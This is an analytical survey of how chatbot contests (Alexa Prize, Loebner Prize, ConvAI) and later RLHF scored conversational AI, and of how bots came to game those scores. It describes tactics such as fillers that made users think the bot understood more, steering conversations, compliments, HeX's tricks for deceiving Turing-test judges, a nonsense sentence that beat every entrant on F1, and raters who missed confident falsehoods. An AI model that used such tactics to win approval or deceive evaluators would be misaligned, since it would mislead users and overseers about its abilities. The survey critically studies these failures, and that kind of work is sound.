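It first removed quiz games, conversations of fewer than three turns, and about the longest 5% of conversations, some of which were long only because users kept repeating themselves.

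### Testing the rankers on users' praise

To compare the rankers, the team paired each of 24,982 replies that users had praised with a random reply from elsewhere in the data. It then checked how often each ranker scored the praised reply higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Ranker | Trained on ratings | Trained on length |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ranker | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| Linear ranker | 77.3% | 74.2% |
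| Another team's neural design | 58.4% | 36.5% |

With equal amounts of data, training on ratings worked slightly better than training on length for the first two rankers and much better for the third, which other researchers had designed for customer service. Training on length could also use the unrated conversations, so the team then gave the length version of its own ranker up to a million examples. Its accuracy rose to 87%, higher than the ratings version had reached. For the linear ranker, length remained worse than ratings however much data the team used.

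The test was too easy to support Shalyminov and colleagues' broad conclusion that developers no longer needed to collect ratings for each conversation. In one example from the thesis, the user has been talking about Darth Vader. The praised reply is a news item about a Darth Vader comic, and the random one offers information about aeroplanes. A ranker can pick the right reply from its topic alone. In a live conversation, it would have to choose among several replies that Alana's components had produced for the same turn, and more than one might be about Darth Vader.

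The test may also have favoured the length version. The team chose praise because it wanted a standard independent of both ratings and length, but its correlations show that praise was much more closely related to length than to ratings. Praised replies therefore came disproportionately from long conversations, which the length version had learned to prefer. How much this helped the length version depends on how the team drew the random replies, because a turn picked at random is also more likely to come from a long conversation.

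The test left out complaints. Shalyminov explains that if a user disliked a reply, a random alternative would almost certainly be bad too, so there would be no right answer. That is sensible, but without complaints the test couldn't show whether a ranker trained on length would avoid replies that annoyed people.

Shalyminov and colleagues recognised this danger, noting that a conversation may be long without being engaging if it contains many misunderstandings, corrections and speech recognition errors. If a user spends eight turns trying to make the bot understand the name of a film, those turns may make the conversation long enough to count as a good example. The ranker then learns to rank the replies that misunderstood the user highly. Removing the very longest conversations eliminates only the worst cases. Companies that later trained chatbots to keep users talking faced a similar risk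 on a much larger scale.

The team compared the ratings and length versions only on recorded conversations, so it didn't find out which one users preferred. The praise test may not have predicted this. In that test, Alana's hand-written formula picked the praised reply 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the linear ranker trained on ratings picked it 77.3% of the time. But when the team had tested an earlier version of that ranker with live users, it beat the formula by only 0.02 stars.

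## Experiments on style, user studies and attempts to raise the score

Having the bot say things like "Wow!" and "um" raised Gunrock's average rating by about 0.75 stars, far more than Alana's team had gained by training its ranker on users' star ratings.

### Adding "Wow!" and "um"

Gunrock's developers and a linguist at the University of California, Davis, ran this test for two weeks in late 2018, shortly after that year's finals. They randomly assigned users to one of four versions of the bot and made no other changes to it during the test. 5,527 people had 5,582 conversations.

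One version added interjections. The actor who voices Alexa had recorded them with exaggerated pitch. The bot might say "Wow!" after a user's answer, "Darn!" after a mistake, or "High five!" when it agreed with an opinion. Interjections appeared in 12% to 18% of the bot's turns. Another version added fillers such as "um" and "hmm" to about 8% of turns, for example when the bot changed the subject or talked about itself. The third version had both, and the fourth had neither.

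| Version | Average gain over the plain version |
|---|---|
| Interjections only | 0.19 stars |
| Fillers only | 0.42 stars |
| Both | 0.75 stars |

(The first two figures follow from the gaps the team reported between those versions and the combined one.)

These effects are large for this contest. The biggest gap between any two of MILABOT's six policies in their first live test was 0.41 stars. According to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis*, the average across all the bots in the semifinals rose by 10% between 2017 and 2018, to 3.2, a gain of about 0.3 stars.

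The team's statistics imply a standard error of about 0.02 stars for the difference between two versions, but it should be at least 0.05, given some 1,400 conversations per version and ratings that vary as much as Sounding Board's did. The analysis may have treated turns from the same conversation as independent. Even with the larger error, a gain of 0.75 stars is very unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that almost nobody in the test talked to the bot twice, so the results can't show whether people still enjoy phrases like "Whoops-a-daisy!" after hearing them many times.

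A livelier voice may be more pleasant to talk to, in which case the bot deserved its higher ratings. But the fillers gave some people the impression that the bot understood more than before, which it didn't. In laboratory sessions with 20 students, several said they liked the fillers, one because it "sounded like she was actually thinking". The designers had put fillers before the bot's answers about its own tastes to simulate thinking.

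The interjections also added words, so the team ran a second experiment to separate the voice from the wording. In it, 85 crowd workers listened to short scripted dialogues and rated Alexa from 0 to 100. Saying the same word, such as "awesome", more expressively raised engagement scores by 6.1 points and likeability scores by 3.4. Fillers alone lowered engagement by 2.4 points and likeability by 2.8. People talking to the bot seem to have liked the "ums" more than people only listening, so a team would keep them for public ratings but might remove them for a panel of judges.

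### Stories, games and search

The University of California, Santa Cruz, entered SlugBot in the 2018 contest. Its designers believed that people don't chat mainly to exchange facts, so they gave the bot stories and games as well as the usual small talk and search. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 10,000 of its conversations from August 2018. The average rating was 3.09.

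The games included riddles and questions such as whether the user would rather face a Tyrannosaurus or a Brontosaurus. After the user chose, SlugBot gave its own choice and a reason, both written by a crowd worker. The stories included fables, personal anecdotes and 50 dreams told as if by an Echo speaker.

| Part of the bot | Average rating of conversations that used it | Average time spent in it |
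|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.01 | 45 s |
| Small talk on a topic | 3.12 | 102 s |
| Games | 3.20 | 104 s |
| Stories | 3.62 | 106 s |

SlugBot had to understand the least when it told stories. It told them in instalments, each ending with a question such as "Beautiful, right?", and the user only had to agree for the story to continue. In small talk, the bot had to work out what the user meant at almost every turn.

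These averages don't show that stories caused higher ratings. Users gave one rating for the whole conversation, and Bowden and colleagues counted it towards every part of the bot used in it. People who heard a story had usually asked for one or accepted the bot's offer, so they may have been enjoying themselves already. SlugBot used search to answer questions, but also as a fallback, reading out the first sentence of a Wikipedia article when it had no better response. Some of the low ratings for search were therefore probably due to earlier failures in the conversation.

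The gap between games and small talk was only 0.08 stars. This was statistically significant but too small to suggest that a team could raise its score much by adding riddles.

### What people said in the laboratory

Bowden and colleagues then asked 16 people to use SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and answer questions about it. Nearly all of them said that the bot had too much control during general conversation. They wanted to choose their own topics and have their answers affect what the bot said next. A team looking only at the public ratings would hardly have noticed this complaint, because small talk had scored almost as well as games.

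The same people were happy to let the bot lead in games. Several explained that they knew what kind of answer to give. A riddle limits the possible replies, as a menu of topics does, but the player has agreed to the rules.

The written answers also showed why participants judged similar conversations very differently. One had expected little from a developing technology and was impressed. Another had expected real communication and found the bot slow and simple. A third blamed SlugBot's introduction, in which it offered to talk about "things you are interested in". If people rate a bot against what they expected, a team could raise its score by having the bot promise less.

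Some participants changed how they spoke to make the conversation go better. One described choosing simpler, less ambiguous topics after finding out what SlugBot could handle. A user who does this may have a smoother conversation and rate it higher, even though the bot hasn't improved.

The laboratory study has its own biases. Its participants averaged 22 years old, and the researchers had told them which parts of the bot to try. They also talked for far longer than the public, whose median conversation with SlugBot lasted 2 minutes 24 seconds. People who enjoy being led from topic to topic for two minutes may find it irritating after twenty. Similarly, many participants found SlugBot's apologies endearing, but some found them tedious after hearing too many.

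### What users expected

In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) studied 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 finalists to infer users' expectations from their behaviour. They found that people treated the chatbot partly as a person and partly as a device.

About 65% of users' queries were social, such as requests for the bot's opinions or stories about itself. Users also expected the bot to infer what they meant. They answered about a fifth of its yes-or-no questions without saying yes or no. For example, when the bot asked one user about ordering food online, the user replied, "I do drive through."

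But users were ruder than they would probably have been to a person. In 9.3% of conversations, they ignored the bot's question about their day and started a new subject. Their median reply was three words long, compared with 21 for the bot. In 38.9% of conversations, they said "Alexa" at least once, often when the bot seemed not to have understood, as if to reset it. Some users objected when the bot claimed to be human in other ways. After it described eating chicken salad sandwiches, one user asked how a computer could eat.

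The other 35% of queries were functional, such as asking who directed a film, and these tended to go with higher ratings. This seems to contradict SlugBot's results, in which search did worst. The difference may be because these users had asked for the information, whereas SlugBot often offered it because it was stuck. Soper and colleagues also suggest that their bot may have been better at functional requests than social ones.

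They concluded that socialbots shouldn't copy human conversation too closely, because people can be unpleasant, hold different opinions and push back, while socialbots exist to give users an enjoyable time. This is reasonable advice for a contest entry, but in a chatbot that people consult about their health or their marriage, it would remove differing opinions and pushback, which are some of the most useful things another person can offer.

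### Complaints and errors

Abigail See and Christopher Manning, of the Stanford team, compared Chirpy Cardinal's mistakes with its users' complaints. They sorted the neural model's errors into seven types and users' signs of dissatisfaction into nine, such as criticising the bot or asking it to clarify. The two matched only loosely. Users overlooked many errors and also complained when the bot had made no obvious mistake. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of personal questions, which some people welcomed and others found inappropriate.

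See and Manning then trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to make the user express dissatisfaction. The model could select the neural generator's candidate reply with the lowest predicted risk. Human evaluators judged these choices better than random ones, but the team hadn't yet used the model in its live bot.

A complaint has an advantage over a star rating because it comes right after the reply that probably caused it. This removes much of the credit-assignment problem that MILABOT's team faced. But the model, like star ratings, reflects only the mistakes that users noticed and minded.

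### Designing for the score

Some ways of raising a score are ordinary product design. Ram and colleagues report that a few teams in the 2017 contest tried to lead the conversation with news, opinions, quizzes and voice games. They single out Edina, from the University of Edinburgh, which also tracked which topics and types of reply each user responded well to. Amazon gave the bots a scrambled code for each customer, so they could recognise a returning customer without knowing their identity. Ram and colleagues write that such strategies led to significant improvements in ratings when teams used them judiciously, but give no separate figure for games.

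Amazon's rules for the last contest, in 2022–23, allowed it to restrict repetitive exchanges that didn't advance social conversation, such as runs of jokes or quiz questions. If a bot broke these limits, Amazon could suspend it, ignore the ratings it had earned that way, or disqualify the team. Users may have enjoyed these exchanges, but Amazon objected that the contest was supposed to advance research on conversation, and a bot can run a long quiz without being able to hold a conversation.

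The bots also gave users small compliments. Gunrock could respond to an opinion with "High five! We share the same thoughts!", and its interjections that reacted to the user, such as "Wow!", were associated with higher ratings than those expressing the bot's own state of mind. Nobody tested flattery separately, so its effect on ratings is unknown. SlugBot could also disagree with users. When a user picked Arwen as the character from *The Lord of the Rings* they would most like to be, it called this an "awesome choice" and then argued for Tauriel. Participants in the laboratory liked the bot to have opinions, and one took them as a sign of intelligence. But a disagreement about a fictional character is minor, so it is weak evidence of how users would have rated a bot that corrected them on something important.

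Teams could also have improved a rating by ending the conversation while it was going well. They had little opportunity, because the user decided when to stop and Amazon wanted long conversations. There is no clear evidence that any team tried it.

Teams sometimes changed their bots because users disliked the content. Sounding Board's developers filtered out material that made people say things like "That's horrible". At the start of the 2017 semifinals, users accused Alana of being anti-Trump and spreading fake news, although it was only reading out headlines. Papaioannou, who led the team, recalls that they worked on the bot every day to give customers "what they wanted, not just what we had envisioned in the lab", and that it began to climb the leaderboard. Papaioannou doesn't say how the team dealt with the headlines.

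### Soliciting and faking ratings

Good design earns ratings from people who mean them. A team could also try to get high ratings by asking or paying for them, or by creating false ones. Amazon's rules for 2022–23 prohibited teams from:

- rating their own bot or anyone else's
- paying for ratings or agreeing to exchange them
- offering the public prizes or other inducements
- using scripts or bots to generate conversations or ratings
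- encouraging anyone else to do these things.

The ban on rating other teams' bots also covered sabotage, such as giving a rival one star. Amazon could disqualify a team for any of this. The clause doesn't mention bots that ask users for five stars, but it covers "inappropriate means" in general and lets Amazon decide what those are.

The papers, announcements and press reports discussed so far describe no case of a team buying, trading or faking ratings. This is only weak evidence that it never happened. Teams had no reason to admit it in their technical reports, and Amazon could throw out ratings or disqualify a team without giving a public explanation.

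UC Irvine invited people at the university to test its entry, ZotBot, through a form. It also told them that anyone with an Alexa device could say "let's chat" and rate one of the competing bots, and that the ratings would decide which teams advanced. This wasn't dishonest, but in a contest where people could choose their own university's bot, the team with the most supporters would have had an advantage.

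### What the safeguards could prevent

Random, anonymous assignment was the main defence against such loyalty. Under the 2023 rules, finalists were chosen based on the last 14 days of the semifinals. If a bot averaged 3.65 stars and got 2,300 ratings a day, as Sounding Board did in 2017, supporters would have to add about 2,600 five-star ratings to raise its average over that period by 0.1 stars. If Amazon divided its traffic equally among ten bots, supporters would need about 26,000 conversations to be assigned their own bot that often.

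Random assignment works only if people can't recognise the bots. Otherwise, a bot's supporters could give one star to any rival they reached, which would make most of those 26,000 conversations useful to them. Amazon required bots to stay anonymous. In the last contest, it would reveal a bot's identity to the user only after the rating, if at all. Someone who had tested a bot beforehand might still recognise it by its jokes.

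Amazon could also limit how many ratings it counted from one customer and discard those from people using several accounts or from automated scripts, which made it harder for a few enthusiasts to distort the average. In its experiments, MILABOT's team dropped all ratings from people who had rated the bot before. Ram and colleagues instead used the average rating from frequent users as a separate measure of quality, because those users knew what to expect and could compare one bot with another. Discarding repeat users' ratings prevents their experience with another version from affecting an experiment, but it also removes the users best able to notice when the bot repeats its stories.

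None of these measures affected a bot that honestly charmed people for two minutes. The finals offered some protection against this, because the judges didn't know which bot they were hearing and the people talking to the bots could be less obliging than the public. In 2017, one of the people talking to the bots, a television and radio host, kept turning down the topics they suggested and going off on tangents. None of those conversations lasted more than four and a half minutes. A bot that depended on users following its lead could do well in the public ratings but badly in the finals. A lively voice could still sway the judges, as Gunrock's interjections swayed the crowd workers who heard them.

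The wildcard let Amazon consider qualities that users couldn't easily assess. The most important was accuracy. *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings* (Hakkani-Tür, 2018) lists it among the 2018 criteria, along with ratings from customers and from Amazon's own judges. Amazon chose the wildcard at its own discretion, so the teams had to trust its judgment instead of the public's.

In 2023, Amazon offered separate science prizes of $250,000, $50,000 and $25,000, the same amounts as for the best-performing bots. Every team that completed the semifinals could compete. Teams submitted summaries of their experiments at two stages, and a panel of scientists questioned the teams Amazon shortlisted and scored them from 1 to 10. The prizes gave students a reason to try ideas that might not raise their star ratings, though they didn't make those ratings more reliable. Ratings still mattered,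 because Amazon could require a minimum average for entry to the semifinals.

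## The Loebner Prize and ConvAI: other ways of scoring

Alexa Prize teams competed for high star ratings from users who mostly wanted to be entertained. Other chatbot contests asked people to judge something else, or scored the bots with a formula. Comparing them with the Alexa Prize helps separate the tactics that star ratings encouraged from those that work on people in general. The comparison is rough because the contests also differed in technology, conversation length, and whether people typed or spoke.

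### Ranking programs by how human they seem

Hugh Loebner founded an annual prize for the program that judges considered most human. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, described it in a critical paper, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing. Each judge typed to eight hidden partners (six programs and two people) for about seven minutes apiece, then ranked them from least to most human. The program with the highest average rank won. Judges also drew a line across their ranking to show where they thought the programs ended and the people began, but this didn't affect the prize.

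Two rules helped the programs. Each entrant chose a topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges classified it as human. It used tricks from ELIZA. One judge complained about the weather, mentioned being ready for some fun and asked for a joke. The program remarked on the weather, probably because it had detected a keyword, then asked why the judge needed to tell it about being ready for fun. Both replies referred to what the judge had said, so the program could seem to be paying attention.

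The choice of topic also helped the program, because a judge could take nonsense as whimsy and an apt reply as a sign of a person. Shieber compares this to PARRY, a 1970s program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its transcripts couldn't tell it from real patients, since they expected paranoid people to be unresponsive. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the experiment by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

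The rule against trickery also stopped judges from checking whether they were talking to a program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how to expose the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but both would have broken the rule.

Some of the judges' mistakes may have come from the voting form. The organisers had told them that at least two partners were people, and equipment failures left exactly two. A judge who mistook one of those people for a program therefore had to count a program as a person to reach two. Robert Epstein, the contest's director, replied that this could have happened in only two cases, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one real person. Epstein's second point is convincing, because the rankings didn't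 depend on where judges put the boundary between programs and people.

Judges could also penalize a person for good answers. One of the two people was a Shakespeare enthusiast whose answers were so detailed that three judges, by Shieber's count, took her for a computer. Alexa users probably had no reason to give a bot a lower rating for knowing a lot.

In *Turing Test, Etc*, one judge told Seibel (1992) that the weaker programs were recognizable because they repeated their answers and ignored questions. A program posing as a seven-year-old introduced itself twice as Lori and answered questions about both maths and reading with "Acts are the way we make changes." The judge called it "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program".

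### Did the prize reward the wrong work?

Shieber argued that a prize helps a field only if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond current technology. He imagined an annual flying contest in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone wins the first prize with springs on their shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so everyone comes back with bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers announce that there has been little progress in flight. Epstein had similarly said that conversation programs had made little progress since ELIZA.

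Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that a dependable annual prize gives people time to pursue long-term goals because there will always be another contest. He also thought that work on springs might have had unexpected benefits, such as a more comfortable coach for Mozart, who complained about his ride to Vienna.

A guaranteed prize lets someone work patiently, but it also rewards whoever has the best trick that year. Weintraub won again in 1992, with "men vs. women" as the supposed topic, and had won four times by 1995.

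### How to win by cheating

Jason Hutchens wanted to show that something was wrong with the Loebner Prize by winning it with a program built in a month. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) describes the program, HeX, which won in 1996. The organisers had lifted the restrictions on topics and trick questions in 1995, so HeX had to handle judges who were trying to expose it as a program.

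Hutchens began by reading transcripts of earlier contests. The biggest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word, and longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. HeX then tried a series of methods, in roughly this order.

| What HeX did | Why it could work on a judge |
|---|---|
| Gave a prepared answer to a keyword, never using the same one twice | Small talk is predictable, so ordinary questions got specific answers. HeX said it came from Perth and complained about the cold. |
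| Detected common tests, such as sums and nonsense words, and made a joke | The joke looked like the reaction of someone who had seen through the test. |
| Generated random text containing at least two of the judge's keywords | The judge could find a connection between the text and their own words. |
| Put part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates | Asked "What is a glooble?", HeX could say it didn't know what a glooble was, as a person might. |
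| Sometimes raised a new subject | HeX had prepared answers if the judge took it up. |
| Accused the judge of bad grammar | The judge could blame their own typing for the failure. |

HeX also imitated a person's typing speed, pauses and mistakes, because judges could see each message as it appeared.

The template replies resemble the Alexa Prize bots' fallbacks. In one test, a person told HeX they were feeling great, and it answered, "If you are feeling great, it's your business, mate!" The reply is odd, but it repeats the person's words and has some personality. Hutchens wrote the paper before the contest, so it doesn't report which methods fooled the judges. HeX's win therefore supports the combination of methods, not any one of them.

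Thomas Whalen's entries provide better evidence about steering. He won in 1994, when the contest still restricted topics, with a program that answered questions about a single subject. In 1995 judges could talk about anything, so Whalen tried to narrow the conversation by giving the program a character and a story to tell. It played a night cleaner whose boss suspected him of stealing a radio. The cleaner worked during prime-time television and barely read, which gave him an excuse for not knowing about many things. The program answered questions about the job and the radio well, but it did badly on other subjects and lost to Weintraub's program.

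Whalen observed that Loebner judges preferred their own topics to those the program offered. They also disliked "I don't know" but accepted non sequiturs, which Whalen had refused to use. Alexa users often accepted a bot's suggestions because they wanted something to talk about, whereas the judges were there to test the programs. Steering the conversation therefore seems to depend on a cooperative user, but changing the subject after a question worked on both groups.

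Judges of humanness could also reward behaviour that would probably annoy ordinary users. One human participant in 1994 was openly rude and irritable, was ranked the most human of all, and attributed this to showing emotion. Whalen's cleaner swore at a judge. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, had strong opinions about guests President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. Recent news helps a program seem human because a judge may assume nobody has had time to program a response to it. By contrast, Alexa Prize teams mostly kept their bots out of political arguments.

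A trick could help a program win without fooling any judge, because the prize went to whichever program ranked highest. In 2001, a judge asked a program whether it knew what a non sequitur was, and it answered, "Yes, but I'm not going to tell you; trade secret." The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that the programs were far too clumsy to fool the judges that year.

### ConvAI: votes on single replies

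The first Conversational Intelligence Challenge, or ConvAI, took place in 2017. People discussed a short passage by text without knowing whether their partner was a bot. *The RLLChatbot* (2018), a paper on one of the entries, explains that they could vote each reply up or down and then rate the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement. Votes on single replies would have spared MILABOT's team much of the difficulty of dividing one rating among many turns.

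Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that the best bot in the first contest averaged 2.7 for quality, compared with 3.8 for people. They also admit that not everyone enjoyed discussing encyclopedia articles. The organisers switched to small talk for the second contest, in 2018. Each speaker received a persona of about five sentences, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children", and the two had to get to know each other.

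### When a formula does the scoring

The organisers of ConvAI2 first scored the entries automatically, by comparing them with conversations between people. They used three measures.

- **Perplexity** is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words a person actually said next.
- **Hits@1** is how often the model picks the person's actual reply from a list of 20.
- **F1** measures how many words the model's reply shares with the person's reply.

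F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the person's reply) with recall (the share of the person's words that are in the model's):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The organisers found that a bot could beat every entrant on F1 by always saying "i am you to do and your is like". That reply scored 19.6 on the hidden test set, compared with 19.5 for the best entry, from the company Hugging Face.

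The sentence consists of very common words. If the person had said "i like to ski", the nonsense sentence would have an F1 of 46%, because three of its nine words match three of the person's four. A sensible alternative such as "skiing is my favourite sport" would score zero because it shares no words with the person's reply. The organisers ranked each team by its best position on any one measure, so a bot that said only the nonsense sentence would have qualified for the next round.

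Hits@1 had a related weakness. When the organisers added the other speaker's last message to the list of possible replies, most models they tested did worse. The models had learned to pick replies that shared words with that message, and a copy of it shares all of them. ELIZA's repetition of people's words would also have suited this measure.

### Volunteers and paid raters

The organisers also invited volunteers to chat with the bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of the conversations were senseless or offensive. In one, the person typed "Bye" over and over, the bot asked "What video games?", and the person gave it 5 out of 5. A pleasant conversation about dogs got 4. Dinan and colleagues had no systematic way to separate serious conversations from pranks, so they ignored all the volunteers' scores.

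This was safer than trusting the scores, but it lost information. Pranks don't necessarily favour one bot over another, and Amazon relied on thousands of ratings to average out such oddities. The volunteers' conversations were also closer to ordinary use than those of the paid raters who decided the contest.

The paid raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each chatted for four to six turns and answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. Every bot got 100 evaluations. One of the seven qualifying teams dropped out.

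| Team | Place on automatic measures | Place with paid raters | Enjoyment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | 1 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 2 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | 3 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 5 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 6 | 1.60 |

People playing the same role scored 3.48. Among these six bots, the two rankings had a weak negative rank correlation (−0.31). That could easily be chance with so few teams, and the automatic round had already removed most of the weaker entries. But ADAPT Centre, which had the second-highest F1 score, came last with raters, and one of the organisers' own example bots tied with Little Baby for third despite an F1 of only 11.9.

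To find out why Hugging Face had lost, two of the organisers scored a sample of conversations without knowing which bot was which. They also preferred Lost in Conversation, and often complained that Hugging Face's bot asked too many questions. It started a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people.

The winner repeated itself across conversations. Only 86% of its replies were unique, compared with 97% for Hugging Face's bot. Raters were unlikely to notice because each had just one short chat. Dinan and colleagues warn that regular users could tire of the repetition. They also suspect that bland, "safe" replies may earn higher scores, as MILABOT's team had found with its own paid workers.

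### Changing one habit at a time

The contest compared bots that differed in many ways, so it couldn't show whether Hugging Face lost the prize because its bot asked too many questions. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested this on the same task by varying the behavior of a single neural model. For each of 28 settings, more than 100 crowd workers rated the model after six turns on enjoyment, humanness and six other qualities.

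The researchers reduced repetition by adjusting each word's score as the model wrote:

new score = log of the word's probability + weight × feature

The feature might be 1 if the word would repeat a two-word phrase from one of the bot's earlier turns, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 then makes the word about 33 times less likely relative to other words. The researchers used the same method to favour rarer words, which make replies more specific.

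To control how often the bot asked questions, they retrained the model on groups of examples with different shares of questions, giving each group its own label. They could then set the rate by choosing a label, while the model determined when the questions came.

| What they varied | Level in human conversations | Most engaging level | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases repeated from the speaker's earlier turns | 4.7% | 0.8% | 2.93 |
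| Rarity of words (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.96 |
| Replies containing a question | 28.8% | 65.7% | 2.99 |

The original model scored 2.29 and people scored 3.04, adjusted for how generous each rater was. Most of the improvement came from reducing repetition, and the researchers kept some repetition control while testing the other two habits. The differences among the three best settings are well within the margins of error.

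The evidence for specificity is mixed. When the researchers controlled it by retraining instead, the dullest setting scored 2.93, almost as high as the best. But when raters compared two conversations side by side, 84% found a bot with rarer words more interesting than the version without them, though the two bots had scored 2.93 and 2.84 for interest on the ordinary scale. As in the studies of Alexa Prize ratings, the preference was much clearer when raters compared bots directly than when they scored each one separately.

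The researchers also tried to make replies more relevant. They had checked 100 examples themselves and found that one setting made the bot less likely to ignore the user, but crowd workers rated the bot a slightly worse listener with that setting. See and colleagues suggest that the workers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers did, and minded generic, unrelated ones less. Loebner judges had also tolerated non sequiturs.

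### Engaging and human are different targets

The results for questions seem to contradict the complaint about Hugging Face's bot.

| Replies containing a question | Engagement | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| 17% | 2.88 | 2.46 |
| 49% | 2.88 | 2.40 |
| 66% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| 80% | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| Nearly 100% | 2.74 | 2.19 |

Even when the bot asked a question in almost every reply, only 12% of raters said it asked too much. Hugging Face's bot may have asked poor questions, or asked them at the wrong moments. See and colleagues warn that people may be less patient with questions in real life, since participants in this task were instructed to get to know each other. Still, Chirpy Cardinal's star ratings also fell slightly when its team removed questions, so the preference for questions wasn't confined to paid raters.

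The bot's humanness ratings fell as it asked more questions. Each drop was small compared with the margins of error, but the trend makes sense, because people on this task asked questions in fewer than a third of their turns. A bot that asks about your job, pets and favourite food in quick succession may be enjoyable to talk to for six turns but not seem very human.

The setting rated most human stopped the bot from repeating phrases within a reply or copying them from the user, but had no special control over questions. It scored 2.62 for humanness, compared with 2.35 for the most engaging setting. The difference may be partly luck, because it is less than twice its standard error and the researchers had picked out the best of 28 settings. The more human setting was also almost as engaging as the most engaging one, at 2.97. The team noticed its advantage too late to combine it with more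 questions, which might have produced a bot that scored well on both measures.

The most engaging bot setting came within 0.05 points of people on engagement but fell a full point short of them on humanness, so raters could enjoy talking to something they believed was a bot.

### Which tactics needed star ratings?

Loebner entrants changed the subject and invented personal lives long before users could rate bots with stars, so star ratings can't be the only reason socialbots did the same. Loebner judges scored how human a bot seemed, and an invented life could help with that. Amazon didn't ask its bots to pass as people, so their invented stories were useful only if they entertained users.

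| Scoring rule | Tactic rewarded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rank programs by humanness | Non sequiturs, jokes in place of answers, an invented life | Repeated wins for such programs, but no test of each trick alone |
| Words shared with a person's reply | Using very common words | Strong: a fixed nonsense sentence beat every entrant |
| Paid raters' enjoyment | Avoiding repetition, asking many questions | Strong for repetition and weaker for questions, from a controlled experiment |
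| Paid raters' guess at whether the partner is human | Not copying the user, asking fewer questions | Suggestive: small differences in the same experiment |
| Users' stars | Steering, questions, a lively voice | Strong for voice, weaker for questions, and mostly correlations for steering |

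## Later training on paid raters' judgments

Developers of language models came to rely on paid raters, who compared answers to other people's questions, rather than on customers rating their own conversations. The founding paper of this approach, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), appeared in June 2017, weeks before MILABOT's first live test. The researchers trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward.

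### The standard procedure

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Raters liked these summaries very much, but the researchers warned that the models might be exploiting raters' reliance on simple heuristics. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same sequence of comparisons, reward model and optimisation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which could handle a wide range of requests:

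1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.
3. A reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores.

In the last step, the algorithm maximised roughly this quantity:

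reward model's score − β × log(new model's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability)

The subtracted term penalizes the model for differing from the one trained to imitate the contractors, and β sets the penalty's strength. The procedure worked well by its own standard, since the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

This arrangement removes the credit-assignment problem that MILABOT's team faced, because each round of training consists of one prompt and one answer, and the score applies only to that answer. But the score doesn't reflect what happens later in the conversation. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

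### Bland, confident and agreeable answers

MILABOT's paid workers overrated generic replies. Later raters read fuller answers from much better models, and they made different mistakes.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked one group of crowd workers to mark errors in models' answers and another to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and much more than factual errors did.

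The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the raters. When they checked a sample of answers themselves, they found that the crowd workers had missed many factual errors, and had missed more when the answer sounded confident. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident.

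Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence about RLHF, because the two models differed in other ways too.

A confident falsehood and a bland reply are nearly opposite in style, but both look acceptable to someone who judges quickly. The raters missed these problems for different reasons. MILABOT's workers couldn't see that a line would become tedious after ten turns, however carefully they read, while Hosking's raters could have caught more errors with more time or expertise. A remedy for one problem therefore wouldn't necessarily help with the other.

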